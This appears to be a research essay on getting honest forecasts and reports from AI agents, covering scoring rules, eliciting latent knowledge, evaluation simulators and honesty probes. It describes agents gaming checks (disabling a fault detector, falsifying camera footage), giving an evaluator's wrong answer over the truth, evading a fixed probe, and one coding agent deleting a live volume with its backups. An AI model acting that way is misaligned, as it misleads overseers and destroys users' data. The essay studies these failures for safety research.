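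Suppose an agent believes that restarting the server has a 0.6 chance of working, and reports this honestly. Whether it reports 0.1 or 0.3 for the restore, the observer restarts the server and sees only the result of the restart. The agent's score can depend on which number it reported for the restore, but not on which number is right, because the observer has no evidence about that. If reporting 0.1 earned a higher score, even an agent that believed 0.3 would score higher by reporting 0.1.

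### Giving every action a chance

The observer can get around this by sometimes taking the action that looks worse. Decision making is *strictly proper* when the forecaster has an incentive to reveal its beliefs about every action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows that this requires a completely mixed strategy, in which the decision maker gives every action a positive probability.

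Randomising alone does not make honesty the best strategy. Suppose the observer takes the better-looking action 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent of the time, and keeps using the ordinary score. An honest agent gets 0.7615 on average (0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 0.91). With the lie that puts the restart at 0.05, the agent averages about 0.905, because the lie lowers its score only on the rare occasions when the observer restarts.

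The observer also has to divide the payment by the probability of the action taken. If π(a) is the probability that the observer takes action *a*, the agent earns

[1 − (o − p)²] / π(a)

A forecast about an action that had a 1 percent chance therefore pays a hundred times as much if the observer takes that action. To find what the agent expects to earn, multiply each action's payment by the chance that the observer takes it, and add the results. The π(a) in the multiplication cancels the π(a) in the division:

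Σ π(a) × [1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²] / π(a) = Σ [1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²]

Here *p* and *q* are the report and the belief for each action. The probabilities of the actions no longer appear, so the agent gains nothing by influencing them, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) also points out. This leaves one Brier score for each action, which is highest when p = q, whatever the agent reports about the other actions. The agent therefore does best by being honest about all of them. In the server example, an honest agent scores 1.67 (0.76 + 0.91). Lying about the restart lowers the score to about 1.37.

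Choosing the action at random also prevents the severity of the fault from influencing the choice, so each action's logged success rate is the rate the observer would get by imposing that action.

The costs depend on how rarely the observer takes the worse action. The table gives them for an honest agent on the server. The standard deviation measures how much a single payment typically differs from the average of 1.67.

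| Chance of restoring the backup | Faults cleared per 1,000 | Payment when a restore fails | Standard deviation of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 1.98 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 550 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 595 | 99 | 9.3 |
| 0.1% | 599.5 | 990 | 29.7 |

If the observer restores the backup half the time, payments are steady but the server is mostly broken. If the observer restores it only once in a thousand failures, almost no repairs are lost, but nearly everything the agent earns for its restore forecast depends on that one rare event. This would be a gamble for a person paid this way, and a very noisy signal for a machine trained this way, which might need an enormous number of episodes to learn that its restore forecasts matter.

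Some actions are too harmful to take even with a small probability. At PocketOS, a coding agent guessed that deleting a storage volume would affect only a test copy of the data. A payment scheme that gave the agent a strict incentive to forecast deletions honestly would require someone to delete a volume occasionally, even when the forecast was "this will destroy the live database". The observer would also have to follow the random draw, despite having a strong reason to skip it and take the better action once the forecasts are in. An agent that expects the observer to skip the draw has the same incentives as under a deterministic choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a firm that can't or won't commit to acting at random and always follows the best-looking advice.

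### What an observer can learn without randomising

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such a firm can still get an honest recommendation from one expert, along with an honest statement of the recommended action's expected utility, but in general nothing more. If the firm also rewards the expert for accurately predicting the probability of a particular outcome, or how widely the results might vary, the expert is tempted to recommend whichever action makes those things easy to predict.

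They show that any payment scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a cleared fault is worth 1 and an uncleared fault 0, so that the expected utility of a restart is 0.6. The observer lets the agent buy shares that each pay 1 if the fault clears. The price rises with each small fraction of a share, so that *m* shares cost m²/2 in total. An agent that expects the recommended action to be worth *q* earns, on average,

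m × q − m²/2

The agent's expected profit is highest at m = q, where it equals q²/2, so the observer can infer what the agent expects from the number of shares it buys. If the agent recommends the restart, it buys 0.6 of a share and expects to make 0.18. If it recommends the restore, it buys 0.1 of a share and expects to make 0.005. The agent can no longer profit from a predictable failure, because the shares pay only for success. The observer must never let the agent bet against the project, because that would make predictable failures profitable again.

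With two outcomes, the expected utility equals the probability of success, so the observer learns the agent's full forecast for the restart, but only that the restore looked worse. With more outcomes, the observer learns less. An agent that values an action at 0.6 may expect a complete repair six times in ten, or a certain but partial repair worth 0.6. A supervisor worried about data loss would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the shares.

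Boeken and colleagues get a stronger incentive for honesty by assuming the observer knows in advance that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount. The observer can then reward the agent with the utility obtained plus a Brier score multiplied by that amount. The gap on the server is 0.5, so a multiplier of 0.4 is safe. An honest agent has an expected score of 0.904 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76), while an agent that steers the observer towards the restore has an expected score of 0.464 (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91). The restore is more predictable, but its higher Brier score is too small a gain to make up for the lost repairs. This gives the agent a strict incentive to report the whole distribution truthfully for the recommended action, but still not for the others. The method also requires the observer to know the size of the gap, which is part of what it was trying to find out.

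Several forecasters can also check one another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. With two forecasters, each can receive its own score minus its rival's. The observer takes the action with the most favourable forecast from either of them. If one agent understates the restart at 0.05 and its rival honestly says 0.6, the observer restarts the server, and the first agent loses about 0.30 to its rival. Steering the observer toward an action that is easier to predict brings no advantage, because it raises both scores equally. Forecasts about untaken actions aren't scored, though, so a forecaster has no reason to lie about them but no strict reason to be honest either. The method also needs forecasters that can disagree, because two copies of one model that always give the same answer would both receive zero whatever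 they said.

These schemes assume that the agent cares only about its payment. An agent that advises on its own actions may also prefer a particular action, for example because that action finishes the task sooner. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision. The observer then has to correct for the agent's stake, which requires knowing what the agent wants.

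### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect an outcome even when there is only one action to take. Suppose an operator reads the agent's forecast before each restart, and gives the server more time to come back up if the forecast is high. Let the chance of success be 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the forecast. Then 0.6 is the only forecast that equals the resulting chance of success. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point* and treat it as the standard of honesty, since it matches what the agent believes after making it.

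The Brier score doesn't reward the honest forecast. With the new chance of success in the formula, the agent's expected score is 0.7 + 0.1p, which rises until p = 1. An agent that forecasts certain success has an expected score of 0.8, although restarts then work only 80 percent of the time. The honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.76. Exaggerating makes the restart more predictable, which raises the expected score by more than the lost accuracy lowers it.

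When the forecast has less influence on the outcome, the distortion shrinks but doesn't vanish. If the chance of success is 0.48 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is again 0.6, and the highest-scoring one is about 0.63. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any smooth strictly proper scoring rule, under mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes under 1,000 randomly generated influences. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the probabilities that followed from it averaged 0.10.

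When there are only two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the observer likes, but the stakes then have to vary wildly between forecasts. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

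Some situations have several fixed points, which are forecasts that match the probability that results from publishing them. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. An honest forecast earns an expected Brier score of 0.91 at either 0.1 or 0.9, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the future in which the bank probably survives.

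A different way of training removes the incentive to manipulate. The trainer holds the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, so the agent learns to match what happened after its previous forecast and is never rewarded for changing the outcome. On the server with the attentive operator, a forecast of 0.9 leads to a success rate of 0.75, the agent adjusts its forecast to 0.75, the rate falls to 0.675, and both eventually settle at 0.6. At the bank, the forecast settles at 0.1 if it starts at 0.5, and at 0.9 if it starts at 0.7. The forecasts become honest, but the bank's chance of failing depends on an arbitrary first forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to a model of this kind and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourage manipulation.

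There may also be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays correct once it is acted on. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. A forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, and cases rise, so either forecast turns out wrong. This can be avoided by asking for one forecast with distancing and another without. Both can be right, because the forecast affected cases only through the government's decision, which each question takes as given. But the government will make only one of the two decisions, so the forecast for the other goes unchecked.

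### Running the other branch

Most of this theory treats the forecaster as an adviser to a firm, which can't repeat a year to try a different action. With software, an observer can save the state of a server and of the agent managing it, make two copies, then restart one and restore the backup on the other. The observer can then score both forecasts against actual outcomes without taking a bad action on the real server. The observer can also erase the agent's memory between runs, so that what it saw on one copy doesn't influence its forecasts on the other.

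One run of each branch gives only one success or failure, so the observer needs more. Boeken and colleagues provide a score that suits repeated runs, although they don't discuss copying agents. Run the same action *n* times, with *n* at least 2, and let *r* be the share of successes. The penalty for a forecast *p* is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r) / (n − 1)

The first part is the squared distance between forecast and result, which chance alone will make larger than zero. The second part estimates how much of that distance is due to chance and subtracts it. The penalty therefore averages (p − q)², where *q* is the true probability. Suppose the observer restarts ten copies and six recover. An agent that forecast 0.05 gets a penalty of 0.276, and one that forecast 0.6 gets −0.027. If 0.6 is the true probability, the second agent's penalty averages zero over many batches. An honest restore forecast also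 has an average penalty of zero. Since this score doesn't favour predictable actions, the agent has no reason to steer the observer towards them, and if the observer runs every branch, a lie about any action raises the agent's average penalty.

However, replays test forecasts about the copy, which may differ from the original in ways that matter. Many server faults come from a program that has slowly filled the memory. If the observer copies only the disk, booting the copy acts as a restart and may clear the fault before either test begins. At PocketOS, the deletion destroyed the backups because they were stored on the same volume as the live data. A sandbox that kept its backups elsewhere would have made the deletion look recoverable. Actions that reach people or other companies' systems are even harder to replay, since the observer can't copy a customer who has read an email.

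Scoring an agent on a poor copy of the real system would also train it to forecast the copy's outcomes instead of the real ones. If restarts work 80 percent of the time in the sandbox and 60 percent on the real server, an agent that knows both figures earns an average Brier score of 0.84 in the sandbox for reporting 0.8 and 0.80 for reporting 0.6. The better it understands its situation, the more reliably it will report 0.8, which is wrong for the real server. An observer can guard against this by comparing the sandbox with the real server on the action the agent takes. If restarts work equally often in both, the sandbox's results for restores become more credible, though a copy can match the server on restarts but not on backups. Replays under deliberately varied conditions can also test whether an accurate forecast was merely lucky.

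### Checking an expected effect before acting

When an observer can neither randomise nor copy the environment, the agent can at least look, before it acts, for evidence that its expectation is wrong. In *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) built a procedure called BlackSwan that does this for every action that would change something, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Actions that only read information go ahead as usual.

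The agent first writes down what it expects the pending action to accomplish. It then lists specific ways that expectation could be wrong, tying each suspicion to a particular element of the code it is about to run. It investigates only after making this list, using what it has already seen or further read-only actions, and must mark each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance. If it confirms any suspicion, it stops the action and drafts a replacement.

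Oh and colleagues contrast this with looking for evidence *in favour* of an action. An agent splitting a restaurant bill among last night's guests might confirm the amount and the guest list, yet still charge someone who had cancelled by message. An agent that asks how the split could be wrong has a reason to read the messages. At PocketOS, an obvious suspicion would have been that the volume also held live data, and a read-only look at the volume might have confirmed it.

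The researchers tested the procedure mainly on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications in which agents carry out users' requests. On the 417 harder tasks, an agent running on the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4 percent without any checks and 84.7 percent with BlackSwan. With ACCORD, an earlier method that looks for evidence supporting an action, the agent completed 63.5 percent in the researchers' own reimplementation, while ACCORD's developers had reported 69.8 percent.

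With the model's extended reasoning switched off, asking how an action could be wrong helped only when agents wrote down their suspicions before investigating. Agents that did so completed 81.6 percent of the tasks. Those that formed their suspicions while investigating completed 72.7 percent, about the same as agents that looked for supporting evidence in the same informal way (72.6 percent). Oh and colleagues compare writing suspicions down first to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a hypothesis before they collect data. An agent that raises and resolves doubts at the same time tends to raise the ones it can easily resolve.

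On three of the four models compared for cost, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It also can't examine an action that the agent never proposes. Leaving out a required change was the most common error for every agent tested, and BlackSwan still missed about 16 required changes per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD.

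The procedure tests an agent's beliefs about the present situation better than its forecasts. A read-only check can reveal that a volume holds live data, but finding out whether a restart will clear the fault requires performing the restart. BlackSwan classes such a doubt as impossible to settle in advance and lets the action proceed. The agent also states its expectation as a sentence rather than a probability, so "the restart will clear the fault" doesn't show whether it considers that outcome 60% or 99% likely. Oh and colleagues judged the method by completed tasks, so the higher completion rates don't establish that the stated expectations were accurate.

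Still, an observer who keeps these statements has a record of what the agent said it expected before it knew the result, whereas the PocketOS agent's confession came afterward. If the agent adds a probability, the observer can score it, but only for actions that go ahead. BlackSwan rejected 54.4 percent of the actions it examined, and in ordinary use nobody would find out how many of those would have been harmless. In a simulator like AppWorld, researchers could reset the environment, run the rejected actions and count the harmless ones.

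## Training an agent to report what it believes

An observer has to know what happened to score a forecast, and sometimes they can't find out, even for an action the agent took. Suppose an agent responds to a server fault by disabling the check that detects it. The status page turns green, and an observer who relies on that page records a successful repair. If the agent forecast a 95 percent chance of success, it gets an excellent score even though it never repaired the fault.

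The agent may well have the missing information, since it had to predict how the page would look with the check disabled. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report such information when its trainers can't check the answers. The aim is also broader than a scoring rule's. As Friedl and colleagues point out, a scoring rule gives an agent a reason to be honest while its answers are rewarded, but here the agent has to stay honest after training, when an individual answer may bring no reward.

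### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best rating.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the footage. They would give the same rating to a sequence that stops a robber and to one that lets the robber take the diamond but makes the camera keep showing it in place. Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that falsifies their footage too.

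To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output of the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on scenes they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways.

Two different reporters would answer all of these questions correctly. The *direct translator* restates what the predictor represents about the diamond in human terms. The *human simulator* computes what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. If the robbery is invisible on camera, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there. If the training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct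 translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

### What the agent sees and what its questioner sees

Friedl and colleagues formalize this problem with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows between variables show what influences what. The variables represent the environment, the agent's decisions, and its rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides.

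In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and somebody asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine influences the readings, so the agent can make an informed guess. But no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no measurement of sunshine to base it on.

A variable is *observable* for someone who has direct access to it when deciding, and *latent* for everyone else. Variables that are latent for the person asking the question make training difficult. The agent may know more about them because it has an extra instrument, or because it makes better use of shared data. For instance, a drone and its operator might both receive raw data from a laser scanner that only the drone can turn into shapes and distances.

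Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real environment, which settles whether an answer is truthful, and another for the agent's beliefs, which settles whether it is honest. An answer *y* is honest if, for every alternative *y′*,

P(Y = y | what the agent observed) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observed)

where P comes from the diagram of the agent's beliefs.

### When honest answers are also true

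An honest answer can be false because the agent lacks information or because its model of the situation is wrong. The referee with fallible linesmen sometimes has the first problem. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second with a referee whose linesmen are always right but who believes they have taken bribes. He has all the information he needs and still makes honest mistakes.

The first result, Theorem 4.1, gives conditions that rule out both kinds of mistake. The agent's observations must determine the answer, so that a perfectly accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1. The agent must also come close to being *robustly capable*, which means choosing the best policy however the probabilities in its environment change. For example, a robustly capable weather reporter would stop relying on its wind gauge if it learned that the gauge had jammed. An earlier theorem by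 Richens and Everitt shows that the closer an agent comes to this standard, the more accurate its model must be. An agent that comes close enough has a model that gives the true answer a probability above one half, and its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities and the agent's answer affects only its reward. This excludes cases where the answer changes what an operator does, such as giving a server more time after reading an optimistic forecast. It also excludes most forecasts, because the agent's observations don't determine the outcome, such as whether the next restart will work. The theorem fits questions about the present or the past better, such as whether the last repair cleared the fault or only disabled the check.

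Rewarding true answers would encourage honesty even when the agent is uncertain. If each true answer earns one point, an agent that thinks a restart has a 0.6 chance of working expects 0.6 points for answering "yes" and 0.4 for "no". But developers can only reward answers that their evaluator *judges* to be true.

### An evaluator with predictable blind spots

Suppose an agent labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and earns a point whenever its label matches a human engineer's. The engineer overlooks one kind of bug eight times in ten. An agent that spots such a bug earns 0.2 points on average for answering "incorrect" and 0.8 for answering "correct", so it scores highest by predicting the engineer's label.

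Theorem 5.1 generalises this. If the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a broader term than "human simulator" because the evaluator may be a program.

A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer overlooked the bug only three times in ten, answering "incorrect" would still earn 0.7 points on average, against 0.3 for "correct". So when there are two possible answers and the agent is sure of the truth, lying scores higher only if the evaluator is wrong more than half the time on some kind of case that the agent can recognise. A consistent blind spot, unlike occasional random slips, meets this condition even if it affects only one piece of code in a thousand. However, a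 real agent that falls short of robust capability might never learn to exploit a blind spot that rare.

### An evaluator that is never wrong in training

Developers could respond by training only on questions that the evaluator always gets right. Theorem 5.2 shows that this doesn't guarantee honesty either, if the evaluator would make mistakes on some questions outside training.

1. The developers train the agent on code simple enough for the engineer to label perfectly.
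2. "Give the true label" and "give the engineer's label" are different goals, but they require the same answer to every training question.
3. An agent with the second goal therefore gets a perfect score in training. Its model of the code can be perfect too.
4. After training, somebody shows the agent code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent with the first goal answers "incorrect", and one with the second answers "correct".
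5. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce either of them.

The second agent keeps doing what earned full marks in a situation where its developers no longer want that, and it needs no wish to deceive to do so. Friedl and colleagues prove the same for any two goals that coincide in training and differ later, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

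Training on harder questions can penalize some reporters that simulate a human observer, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, secretly tamper with it, and then label the scene. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and an observer thinks of three, the observer will probably miss the one the operator used. A reporter that simulates this observer would then get the scene wrong and be penalized. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred would get it right, and would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands. In the terms of Theorem 5.2, the developers have a better evaluator, and the theorem still applies to whatever that evaluator would miss.

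### How much the theorem rules out

Theorem 5.2 doesn't give the probability that training produces a dishonest agent. It is compatible with training that produces an evaluation simulator anywhere from once in a million attempts to nearly every time.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may output either. The last step of the argument follows almost directly from this definition. The more substantial claim, established in the earlier steps, is that an evaluation simulator can have a perfect training record. A developer who claims to have trained an honest agent therefore needs some reason other than the agent's training score to think that the method favours honesty.

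The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no training strategy based only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. This doesn't follow if the strategy favours some agents over others that behave identically in training. Learning algorithms do have such biases, and often fit simple functions before complicated ones. If developers could show that their algorithm's biases always favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply to that algorithm.

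The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In the vault, the predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the room" or "in the robber's bag". That translation is easy, but others may not be. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the Alignment Research Center's 2021 work, describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The assumption makes Theorem 5.2 more worrying, because the guarantee fails even when the agent and its developers share the same variables. It also makes Theorem 4.1 less reassuring, because an agent with no variable for "the diamond is in the room" has no most probable value to report.

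The forum post *two challenges for elk* raises a related objection, that a system's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other representations. A network with a human simulator may represent both where the diamond is and where a viewer would think it is, and an observer needs a reason to call the first representation the network's belief. Christiano and colleagues look for a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and improves the system's performance because it tracks that fact. They offer this as evidence of knowledge, without claiming to define it.

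Even a complete solution to the formal problem would give an observer less information than a good forecast does, because an honest agent would report only its best guess, without a probability. Friedl and colleagues also leave out questions about causal structure, such as whether deleting a volume affects the backups.

### Making honesty the easier thing to learn

One way to break the tie is to penalise a feature that only dishonest reporters have. Christiano and colleagues proposed several such penalties and looked for a case in which each would fail.

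The first is a penalty on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. The dictionary should be simpler. But it grows as the predictor's model of the world becomes more detailed, while the model of the person stays the same size. If the predictor's model is detailed enough, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

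Penalising computation time is more likely to work, because a direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. It still fails if simulating a person's reasoning takes little computation on the training questions, though Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that cleverly chosen questions would prevent this.

Another penalty would push the reporter to answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation, before the predictor has produced any footage for a simulated viewer to watch. But a robber might first rig the camera and then steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe but not yet clear whether the robber will take it, so the penalty would reward the reporter for answering before the diamond's fate is settled.

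People could also compare answers across scenes. If a reporter mentions tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical scene where the tampering is harder to see, it is probably simulating a viewer. Christiano and colleagues argue that a dishonest reporter might learn to pass such checks, but they say this argument is far from watertight. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

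More recent experiments suggest that learning algorithms don't reliably favour the truth by themselves. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that train on easy questions and methods that use no human labels. They used data in which something other than truth was more prominent to the model. In one test, the prompt asked whether public statements were factually correct, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. No method did well reliably, and combining methods helped only partly.

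Canavan and colleagues ran these tests on language models from 2024 that answered without writing out any reasoning. Their main training set of easy questions consisted of comparisons between numbers. A stronger model with more varied training might do better, but the results are still a reason not to assume that an agent trained on easy questions will also be honest on hard ones.

### Describing a better evaluator

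If an agent is going to predict its evaluator anyway, developers could ask it to predict an ideal one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluator in each training prompt, then describe an ideal evaluator when they use the model.

In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The researchers rewarded it by varying amounts for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label in the prompt indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they tested it with a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. It wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels. The results varied across the nine training runs, and three failed to overcome the model's habit of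 agreeing.

This problem was easier than the one in the vault. Under the strictest labels used in training, rejecting a wrong answer already scored higher than accepting it, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had seen. When no available evaluator can judge a question, training contains no example of what a perfect evaluator would say. An agent asked to satisfy a perfect evaluator might instead give the answer that would satisfy a very careful human.

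### Rewarding what happens inside the network

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 concern training in which reward depends on the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods could also use evidence from inside the network. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. The researchers trained probes to detect dishonesty in a model's activations, then adjusted the model to reduce the dishonesty the probes detected. They did not reward the model for its answers.

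When the probe stayed fixed during training, the model soon changed its activations enough to satisfy the probe but kept the unwanted behaviour. Continually updating the probes to follow the model's changes improved its behaviour. Qwen3-14B became more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. New probes could still detect dishonesty after training, so the model hadn't simply learned to hide it from them.

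*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a less discouraging result for fixed probes. A probe can stay largely reliable even when its score counts towards the reward, as long as the training algorithm doesn't directly calculate how to change the network to improve that score. The paper also gives evidence for a premise of the vault example, that a network can contain information missing from its answers. After reinforcement learning, some models gave the same verdict on everything, yet a probe could still read their internal state.

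Internal evidence doesn't yet get around the difficulty in Theorem 5.2. The honesty probes learned from examples in which researchers had told a model to lie, so it was known which answers were lies. Using these probes on questions nobody can check again assumes that what works on easy cases will work on hard ones. MASK wouldn't expose an evaluation simulator either, because an agent that always gives the evaluator's opinion would state that opinion as its belief, repeat it under pressure, and pass.

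### Separating facts from what people say about them

The most direct reply since June 2026 is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month after the theorems and shares an author with them, Francis Rhys Ward. The paper proposes changing the data so that predicting people and describing the world become different tasks.

The proposed system would convert most text into records of who said what. "The code is correct" would become "an engineer wrote that the code is correct". The system would reserve the plain form for direct measurements, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth it has to estimate. To explain why the engineer wrote the sentence, it would have to consider whether the code is correct, among other possible causes. A user could then ask what an engineer would say or whether the code is correct, and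 the system would treat these as separate questions.

This works only if the system learns the ordinary meaning of "the code is correct". Nobody supplies the right answer for subtle bugs, so the system might come to treat the sentence as "a good engineer would approve this code". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the factual meaning because a single fact can explain many observations. A hidden bug, unlike an engineer's approval, explains both a later crash and the customers' complaints. They present this as an assumption that needs testing, and they specify what converting the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm.

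They also acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved", because a network could have beliefs that it can't express in sentences. They think safety doesn't require a full solution, because a system that concealed a dangerous plan would have to give many coordinated false answers, and nothing in its training would reward that pattern. Their argument doesn't cover a single wrong answer about what a deletion will destroy, since that requires no coordination.

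## Recovering an agent's predictions from its choices

If training can't guarantee that an agent answers honestly, an observer may want evidence that doesn't depend on its answers. The agent's choices are one source, but a single choice shows only which action the agent ranks higher. The observer can learn more by setting goals whose best first step depends on an action's exact success rate, and watching how the agent's choice changes from one goal to the next.

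Richens and colleagues prove that if any agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, the probabilities that govern its environment can be calculated from its choices, to within a known error. The proof doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent, so it covers *model-free* agents, which learn to choose good actions without any component designed to predict consequences. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that such agents could produce all intelligent behaviour without explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. The theorem implies that an agent can't do well at such a wide range of goals without learning a model of the world, at least in the sense that its choices encode one.

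### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. P, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, stays fixed, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other. The server qualifies if it eventually breaks down again after each repair.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. An observer can chain these goals into a sequence and join several sequences with "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, "restore the backup now, eventually restart a faulty server, and see the fault clear at the next step" has depth three.

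The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals. The observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

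|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often, and enough depth can make up for frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, but if it does so on goals of depth 10,001, we can still estimate a probability of 0.6 from its choices to within about 0.022. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

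### Finding the point where the choice switches

To recover the success rate the agent predicts for a restart, the observer offers it two bets on how many of the next 50 restarts will work.

1. The observer gives the agent this goal: "Either restart now, and then have at most *k* of the next 50 restarts clear the fault, or restore the backup now, and then have more than *k* of the next 50 restarts clear it." Only restarts of a faulty server count towards the 50. The first action doesn't count, and only commits the agent to one of the bets.
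2. The observer starts with a low *k* and records the agent's first action. When *k* is 0, a good agent restores the backup, because at least one restart in 50 is almost certain to work.
3. The observer raises *k* by one and offers the new goal from the same starting point, and so on.
4. At some *k*, the agent's first action switches from restoring to restarting. Dividing that *k* by 50 gives an estimate of the success rate.

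With a true success rate of 0.6, the chances of winning each bet are as follows.

| k | At most k restarts work | More than k restarts work | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 90% | More than k |
| 29 | 44% | 56% | More than k |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | At most k |
| 31 | 66% | 34% | At most k |
| 35 | 95% | 5% | At most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 30, and 30/50 is 0.6. It switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the average for repeated trials.

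The agent's choice of bet is informative because the agent can't improve its odds in any other way. Each trial has to be a restart of a faulty server, and whether the restart works depends on the server. The agent can't reliably choose the better bet without the information needed to identify it.

The goal has a depth of 101, with one sub-goal for the first action and two for each trial (restarting a faulty server and getting the right result). If the agent's failure rate δ is 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 0.073. In this case, though, the agent has to switch at exactly k = 30. It can't accept a bet with less than 90 percent of the better bet's chance of winning, and the worse bet has only 78 percent at k = 29 and 81 percent at k = 30. The formula's bound is looser because it has to cover every possible P, depth and failure rate.

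| Failure rate δ | Possible switching points | Possible estimates | Maximum error from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.073 |
| 0.25 | 29 to 31 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 29 to 32 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | 25 to 35 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.219 |

The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal, so nobody has to carry out the 50 restarts. Richens and colleagues also point out that the observer can halve the range of *k* with each question, which would take about six questions here instead of 50.

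Bets about restores work the same way. An optimal agent switches at k = 5, which gives an estimate of 0.1. When an observer rewards an agent for forecasts, the agent has a strict incentive to be honest about the restore only if the backup is occasionally restored. Bets make an agent choose between predictions about restores even if it never restores the backup in its ordinary work.

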